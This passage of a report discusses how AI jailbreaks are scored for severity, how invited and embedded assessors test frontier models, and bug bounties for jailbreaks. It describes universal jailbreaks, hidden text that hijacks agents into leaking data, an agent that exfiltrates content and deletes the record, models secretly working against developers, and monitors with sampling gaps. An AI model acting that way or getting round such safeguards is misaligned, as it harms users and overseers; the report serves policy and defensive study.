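The order could also make people less willing to report weaknesses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage developers from being open with the government. OpenAI still disclosed AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 the following month, but its situation was different because AISI had found the jailbreaks before the launch and the government had already asked OpenAI to limit the model's release.

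According to press accounts from June cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards. The government lifted its order once Anthropic blocked the reported technique, although Anthropic still expected people to find other jailbreaks. Another developer couldn't tell from this decision which jailbreaks would be serious enough to prompt a new order.

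## How are jailbreaks scored for severity?

At the start of July 2026, just after the government lifted its order on Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help people attack computer systems. The company hopes the scale will let developers and governments describe the risk from a jailbreak in the same terms. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar scale. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, was already using a quite different formula to sort the reports it receives.

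These scoring systems all imitate CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and the Forum mainly ask what a jailbreak gives an attacker that other tools don't. 0DIN asks how many models and subjects the jailbreak works on, and how complete the answers are.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's scale, CJS for short, gives a jailbreak points on four axes:

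| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Nothing that existing tools don't offer (0) | Work of expert quality, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
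| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

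The existing tools include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. The gain is lower if a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, because an expert still has to sort them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that the tests then in use often overrated poor answers. Several jailbreaks also made GPT-4 noticeably worse at a general knowledge test, so an attacker who got past its refusals had a less capable model to work with.

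The total points place a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so two medium jailbreaks don't amount to a critical one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example at each extreme. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, and CJS-0 to an SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials.

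If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if anyone could find and use it. Otherwise the total is a minimum. Assessors can raise the level if they think the points understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
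- The developer has no way to fix it soon.
- It makes another unfixed weakness much worse.

The last reason doesn't fit easily with the rule about zero gain. A jailbreak might provide no gain on its own but complete an attack when combined with another weakness. It is unclear whether an assessor could raise such a jailbreak above CJS-0 or would have to score the combination as a separate finding.

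### The same behaviour at different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of Anthropic's three examples are hypothetical cases in which someone jailbroke a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total score might have been modest. But an assessor could have raised the severity level solely because Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely used software.

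In the remaining example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it also finds Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects that vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each example, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

A CJS level therefore needs a date. Discoverability can change just as quickly in the other direction. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept secret scores zero on that axis, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online.

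The score for the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It would be CJS-0 if smaller models could do the same work, as Anthropic found, but would be high if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's rarer abilities, as officials feared. Later that month, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's severity was still contested.

### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

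The Forum's framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood together produce a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

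| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as the model could manage without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
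| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised computing | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum considers capability gain the most important component and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Presumably, a jailbreak with little gain can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use, and one with a large gain can't get a very low rating just because it is hard to find.

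For example, an attacker might jailbreak a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. People can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the gain is zero. If the model could produce a more powerful attack than the ones for sale, the score would be higher. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum still wants developers to deal with jailbreaks with zero gain through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

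The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 show why it helps to rate severity and likelihood separately. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking skill, so capability gain would probably score 3, as long as the model was well ahead of existing tools. The jailbreaks worked across many kinds of cyber request, so scope would probably also score 3. But AISI's testers had privileged access, which suggests a score of 0 for ease of discovery. If one of the techniques leaked, the ease of discovery score would rise to 3 without any change in the model.

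However, the lowest score on the capability-gain component, 0, is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, while the highest, 3, is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a weak model could meet both descriptions, because it unlocks everything the model can do but provides nothing beyond what other tools offer. Given the framework's purpose, the 0 should probably take priority, but raters would need an explicit rule for this.

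The top score for scope is also fairly easy to reach. A jailbreak that works for both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware gets a 3, the same as one that works for every kind of attack. The difference would matter to a developer deciding which to repair first.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN calls its score the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, or JEF. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, says that 0DIN uses it to sort the hundreds of reports its bug bounty receives each month. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the weights, which work out as:

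JEF score = 2.5 × BV + 1.5 × BM + 3 × RT + 3 × FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects. 0DIN caps the number of vendors at five.
- BM is the share of individual models it affects, with a cap of 31.
- RT, or retargetability, is the share of test subjects it works on. If the jailbreak can't move from one subject to another, RT is zero.
- FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers.

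In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%:

2.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.667 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

Reach across vendors and models contributes 2.55 of those points, out of a possible 4. The formula does not measure whether the answers help an attacker more than a search engine would.

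Suppose a well-known jailbreak works on all 5 vendors, all 31 models and every subject, and produces answers of 80% quality, with information anyone could find in a library. It scores 9.4. Suppose another jailbreak works on only one model and one subject, but gives flawless expert help that isn't available anywhere else. It scores 3.5, because it gets full marks for fidelity but zero for retargetability, and works on only one of the 5 vendors and one of the 31 models. A scale based on capability gain would rank the second jailbreak far above the first.

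JEF also gives each subject equal weight. According to Thal, it now has seven scoring modules, covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, misuse of gene editing, and copyright. Getting a model to recite a novel therefore adds as much to a jailbreak's retargetability score as getting it to help with a weapon. None of the modules covers hacking, so JEF would need a new one to score the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic and the Forum grade.

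JEF has the advantage of counting how many developers a jailbreak affects, which the Anthropic and Forum scales do not. One technique can work on many companies' products, and each company then has to make its own repair, so a bug bounty that handles reports for several vendors has good reason to rank such a technique highly. 0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it considers those models too prone to breaking their own rules. This is a rough way to exclude jailbreaks that achieve very little.

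### Would two raters agree?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent raters give the same jailbreak the same score on any of these scales.

JEF should be the most consistent, because software grades the answers and the rest is counting. But the score depends on which models the rater tries and how many can count toward it. *Quantifying the Unruly*, 0DIN's original description of JEF, capped the number of models at 10 rather than 31. Counting the seven affected models in its example out of 31 would lower the score from 6.95 to 6.24 for the same jailbreak.

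Anthropic's scale relies more on the rater's judgement. Suppose a jailbroken model writes most of an exploit and a skilled person needs a day to finish it. One rater might lower the score for capability gain because the attacker still has to supply expertise, while another might lower the score for ease of weaponisation because the attack takes another day to finish. Anthropic tries to prevent this by using capability gain to cover skill in hacking and ease of weaponisation to cover skill in using language models. But it also defines ease of weaponisation by the effort needed to produce a working attack, which in this case includes hacking. A rater who deducted points on both axes could rate the jailbreak a level lower than one who deducted them on only one.

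Describing the remaining work more precisely might help raters agree. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades requests for demonstration exploits on four levels, by how much work would remain before someone could use the result in a real attack. At the third level, the attacker has a general, reusable way in but hasn't turned it into the final attack. Two raters could probably agree on that more easily than on whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert.

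The closest evidence on agreement comes from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades AI agents by the worst action they took during a test. At level 0, the lowest, the agent does only what the user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction. At level 6, it sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. A panel of AI judges largely reproduced the severity ranking that software had calculated from the logs. But the judges all had trouble recognizing chains of actions that grow more serious step by step, so their agreement didn't guarantee accuracy.

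That task is also easier than rating a jailbreak, because the judges could read what the agent had done. To rate capability gain, someone has to estimate what an attacker could have done without the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to make similar estimates of how much AI would change the risk in one attack scenario. They gave estimates before and after a discussion, and their confidence varied widely. The group was small and considered only one scenario, but the result suggests that capability gain, on which both cyber scales depend most, is also the hardest part to rate consistently.

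### Who sets the baseline?

A rater has to decide which existing tools to compare with the jailbroken model. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum's earlier work on dangerous capabilities, calls this choice of baseline an open question that companies might resolve by harmonising their practices.

The choice is especially important for open-weight models. Anthropic tested models on writing exploits for Google Chrome and found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same measures.

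A jailbreak that lets someone write such exploits with Mythos adds very little if the baseline includes GLM-5.3, but a lot if it includes only Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. One could argue for leaving GLM-5.3 out, because an ordinary criminal may not have the enormous computing power needed to run the full model at a useful speed. A hostile government would have it, so a rater also has to say which attacker the baseline is for.

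It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other jailbroken models. If one technique works equally well on eight similar models, a rater assessing any one of them could say the attacker gains nothing, because the other seven would give the same help. All eight developers could then rate the technique CJS-0, even if none of the models would have helped before someone discovered it. To avoid this, raters would have to exclude from the baseline any help that the same technique unlocks in other models.

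Even with that exclusion, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models. FAR.AI's tests found that some leading models were far cheaper to jailbreak than others. A developer with strong safeguards could reasonably say that a jailbreak of its own model matters little while attackers can use a competitor's. It would be right about the immediate risk, but scoring jailbreaks this way would reduce the pressure on every company to improve.

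### Developers that grade their own models

The cybersecurity newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) argues that a severity scale will have a credibility problem if it is owned by the companies whose models it grades. A developer that rates a jailbreak as minor may avoid an expensive repair or another order like the one in June. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because the developer can still choose a generous baseline or give fewer points initially.

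Software vendors often rate their own vulnerabilities too, but anyone who understands a bug can check most of the answers behind its CVSS score, such as whether an attacker needs an account. To check a jailbreak's capability gain, an outsider needs the technique, which the developer has good reason to keep secret. The Forum's top score also requires a comparison with the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer can run. An institute such as AISI could check the rating under a confidentiality agreement, but neither scale appears to require this.

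Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as tampered training data and misbehaving agents. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project, along with representatives of Anthropic and Google. An independent owner could stop a developer from rewriting the scale to suit itself, but developers would still hold much of the evidence behind each score.

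### Small gains that add up

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair today. Blocking a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell would protect almost nobody, because attackers already have scanners that detect it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and treats the ones those models can find as low-risk.

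But a moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to build a certain attack. A jailbreak saves 10% of that time, raters consider the gain negligible and score it zero, and the developer leaves it unfixed. The jailbreak now counts as an existing tool, so the next one is compared with a baseline of 90 hours. It saves another 10% and also scores zero. After ten such jailbreaks, the attack takes about 35 hours, although none of them was reported as substantial.

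One remedy would be to give each jailbreak a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. Developers would still use the ordinary score to decide how urgently to act, while the second score would show how much attackers' abilities had grown since then. A low ordinary score with a high second score would mean that the jailbreak is no worse than the alternatives, but that the alternatives have become dangerous. Governments might need to know this even if no single developer can do much about it.

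### What a cyber scale leaves out

The same jailbreak can have very different consequences in different products. A customer-service chatbot might only say something embarrassing, while an agent that controls a company's servers could shut them down. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft wants people to judge an incident's severity by consequences like these and not by the technique alone. Neither Anthropic's axes nor the Forum's components cover what the model is connected to, so a hospital would have to work that out for itself. Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations will, because few adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

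Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from software security, starts from those circumstances and produces a decision about how quickly to act instead of a number. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), which compares several systems, derives the inputs for SSVC from existing data. These inputs include whether attackers are already using the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, and how important the affected computer is within its network. A hospital could ask much the same questions about a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS with SSVC for setting federal repair deadlines.

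The other large omission from Anthropic's scale is biology, because breadth counts only hacking tasks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacks assembled by experts were much more likely than random ones to work across three or more areas of risk, which included biological and chemical weapons. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that also unlocked dangerous biology would get no extra points, and could be rated CJS-0 if the model was poor at hacking.

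Anthropic and the Forum couldn't simply apply the same scoring to biology. Anthropic reserves its highest capability gain for output that is useful to experts, but in biology a major worry is that a model could help someone without expert training. Raters would also find the gain harder to measure. They can run an exploit on a test computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely make a pathogen to check a model's instructions.

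In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks researchers for universal jailbreaks of its strictest safeguards, which are known as ASL-3 and aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. This criterion is simpler than a points scale that adds up four scores, but a narrow jailbreak that answered one crucial question about a pathogen might not qualify. 0DIN's formula does include biology, but a model could get full marks for fidelity by repeating what is already in a textbook.

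## What happens to weaknesses found by invited assessors?

An assessor working with the developer's consent can often check things that other outsiders can't. For example, the developer may supply a version of the model without safeguards, so the assessor can compare it with the jailbroken model and judge how much the jailbreak unlocks. In return, the assessor accepts the developer's terms, which usually leave most decisions about a finding to the developer.

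| Step | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer | The assessor never sees the part of the system that has the fault |
| Private report | The assessor | The developer disputes the severity |
| Fix | The developer | There is no deadline |
| Retest | The assessor, if the developer supplies the repaired version | The version supplied differs from the one customers will use |
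| Release | The developer | The model goes on sale with known weaknesses |
| Public summary | Whoever writes it, within the limits of the contract | Missing details make the finding hard to judge |

### The tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes assessments by both government institutes. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two flaws but at first thought they were useless to an attacker, because other protections in the product blocked their use. The team got past those protections only by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

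CAISI discovered how serious the flaws were because its team kept working on them and included experts in both conventional hacking and AI. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, OpenAI could reasonably have rated the flaws as minor. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them.

CAISI reported the attack immediately. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed in its one-day fix. An attack made of several steps fails if any step fails, so correcting a conventional flaw might have been enough to stop it, without making the model better at resisting hijacking. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

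AISI's work for OpenAI took longer and concerned biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring programs. It also turned off account bans and some safeguards so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system. The two teams met about once a week. Retesting was part of the arrangement from the start. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again.

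AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its classifiers. Several of the weaknesses came from the way OpenAI had configured the product, which let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, so a better classifier might not have helped. OpenAI also measured and improved its monitoring using the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

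According to OpenAI, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. This is good evidence about attackers who develop their own jailbreaks on OpenAI's service, but weaker evidence about those who get a finished jailbreak from someone else.

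Anthropic also worked with both institutes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave them early versions of its classifiers, models with different amounts of protection, and live classifier scores. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just that example. The document doesn't say how many weaknesses the institutes found or how long the repairs took, so Anthropic's record is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

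The institutes published much less. The AI Security Institute said in a short statement that its work with developers was meant to inform governments about risks as well as to strengthen the models, and it referred readers to the companies' posts for details. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published about two weeks later by NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, did the same. The 50% success rate, the one-day fix and the number of reports therefore all come from OpenAI, whose products had the flaws. OpenAI could choose which findings to describe, though the institutes would presumably have objected to false figures in a post they were sending readers to.

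### AISI's later findings

AISI has since published more about safeguards under its own name, including the finding that it could bypass every system it tested.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak AISI's testers developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak was "universal" in the sense that it worked on all the requests in the developer's own test set. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards, but AISI did at least say so publicly, so customers could find out that it hadn't checked the repair.

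AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in the last round of testing, so OpenAI must have fixed those after the round ended. Unless AISI checked again, the public has only OpenAI's word that the last fixes worked.

OpenAI released both models, and AISI has no power to stop a release. A rule against launching any model with a known universal jailbreak would be hard to defend, since developers could comply by not looking for one. AISI's findings can still affect which jailbreaks a developer blocks before launch and what customers know about the rest. For both models, the public accounts give the time needed and the effect of the jailbreaks, but not the technique.

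Other invited assessors have published unflattering results. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, which works on biological risks, says the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. In 2025 FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. According to VentureBeat, FAR.AI still criticised OpenAI for relying heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure.

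So developers don't suppress all criticism from the assessors they invite. It is harder to tell how often they suppress some of it, because findings kept secret under a contract wouldn't appear in the public record.

### What the contracts allow

Assessors usually have to promise confidentiality. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can cover a great deal, because much of what an assessor needs to see is confidential.

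Developers want such terms to protect trade secrets, prevent misuse and allow time for repairs. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix weaknesses before publication.

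The last reason is much the same as the argument for an embargo in software security, and it is a good one as long as the delay has a limit. Trade secrets are more difficult, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitor misses dangerous behaviour because it checks only one conversation in ten to save money. The developer could fairly call that fraction a business secret, but without it, readers of the report wouldn't know that 90% of conversations go unchecked. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that overlaps like this lead to arguments and redactions.

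Confidentiality also weakens the assessor's position in disputes about severity and repair times. FAR.AI has described developers contesting the severity of its findings and deciding on their own how long a fix should take. A software researcher can set a deadline and publish when it passes, as Project Zero does, but an assessor bound by a confidentiality clause may not be able to, so the developer has less reason to compromise or hurry.

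Even without such a clause, most assessors need the developer to invite them back. SecureBio's report thanks OpenAI for letting it test the model and looks forward to working with developers again. That is ordinary courtesy, and the 66% figure suggests that SecureBio didn't hold back. But an assessor that criticises a developer too harshly might get less access next time, or none, and outsiders would rarely learn why. Government institutes have other sources of money, but they also test by agreement. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match CAISI's directives. More companies signed in May 2026.

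### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

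Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an assessor's reasons for wanting this access. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model internally. These risks may also depend on the company's procedures, which can't be learned from testing a model. Apollo says tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

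The investigators of that break-in also had too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

The negotiations that followed the September promises were largely about publication. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from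 new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and assessors may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction leaves new evaluators, who have the least experience of dealing with the company, with the least freedom. A right to approve a report goes well beyond a right to correct errors in it, which would make some sense for a newcomer's first report. Anthropic also doesn't say in its statement when an evaluator would stop counting as new.

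On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but a harsh report could still hurt their joint business.

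### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI named its assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and three of the agreements come with published details or limits:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff they may interview |
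| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access". The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

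Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. They will use several models, including at least one that only OpenAI has, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what it got, and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

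Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

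Suppose Transluce discovers that a model deceives users much more often than OpenAI's own tests showed. If OpenAI has already released the model, Transluce can publish the finding, apart from any redactions. If the model is internal-only, the finding will go to the board's committee but not to the public. Transluce didn't say in its announcement whether it could publish the result if OpenAI later released the model. The restriction on internal models is serious because the case for embedding evaluators is largely about the risks from unreleased models.

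Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete check. But if OpenAI refuses to show Apollo a set of training records, readers will know only that Apollo didn't see them, not whether the records showed anything wrong.

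Critics say the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. The article also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

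The critics are right about access, at least in the case of Transluce, which says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Judged by length alone, the six-week pilot would fit the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

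The limits on conversations matter more because of a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who knows about a weakness may now hesitate to mention it to an assessor, especially if OpenAI has to be told about the conversation first.

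The embedded arrangements are too new to show how often developers will use their powers over publication. Transluce's staff start work at OpenAI in early December, so their six weeks will end in January 2027 at the earliest.

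## Where can an outside researcher report a weakness?

Researchers without an invitation from a developer have to find their own way to report a weakness. This is fairly easy for an ordinary software bug, but most developers exclude jailbreaks from their public bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

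### OpenAI

OpenAI has three bounty programs. One of them, the security bounty, covers faults in its products and servers, such as one that lets a user see another customer's data. It excludes what a model writes, unless the output causes a security problem that OpenAI can verify.

In March OpenAI (2026) added a public safety bounty, mostly for flaws involving agents. A researcher can report hidden text that hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and of answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them.

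The 50% rule keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on attacks they can't reproduce, a problem that Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* also describes. But the rule also excludes some dangerous attacks. If 10,000 people have agents that read their email, an attack that works 5% of the time could hijack 500 of those agents. A borderline attack can also fail OpenAI's check by chance. If an attack works exactly 50% of the time and the staff try it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would have been close to the limit.

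OpenAI takes reports of jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information through a private programme. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the earlier round for GPT-5.5, participants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, only the first complete success would earn the full $25,000, and the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

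### Anthropic

Anthropic's biology bounty is also closed to the public, and researchers have to apply to join. Participants can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. They get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak has to get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers by an internal rubric and pays more for detailed and accurate ones.

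Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they can't disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or anything about the questions and classifiers. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

People outside Anthropic's bug bounty programme can use a public form, described in the company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), to report universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Since May 2025, the company has accepted reports of such jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It also has an email address for reporting jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to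 report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer. Their claim is more defensible if they mean a channel with clear terms, because the page with the form does not promise payment, a reply or legal protection.

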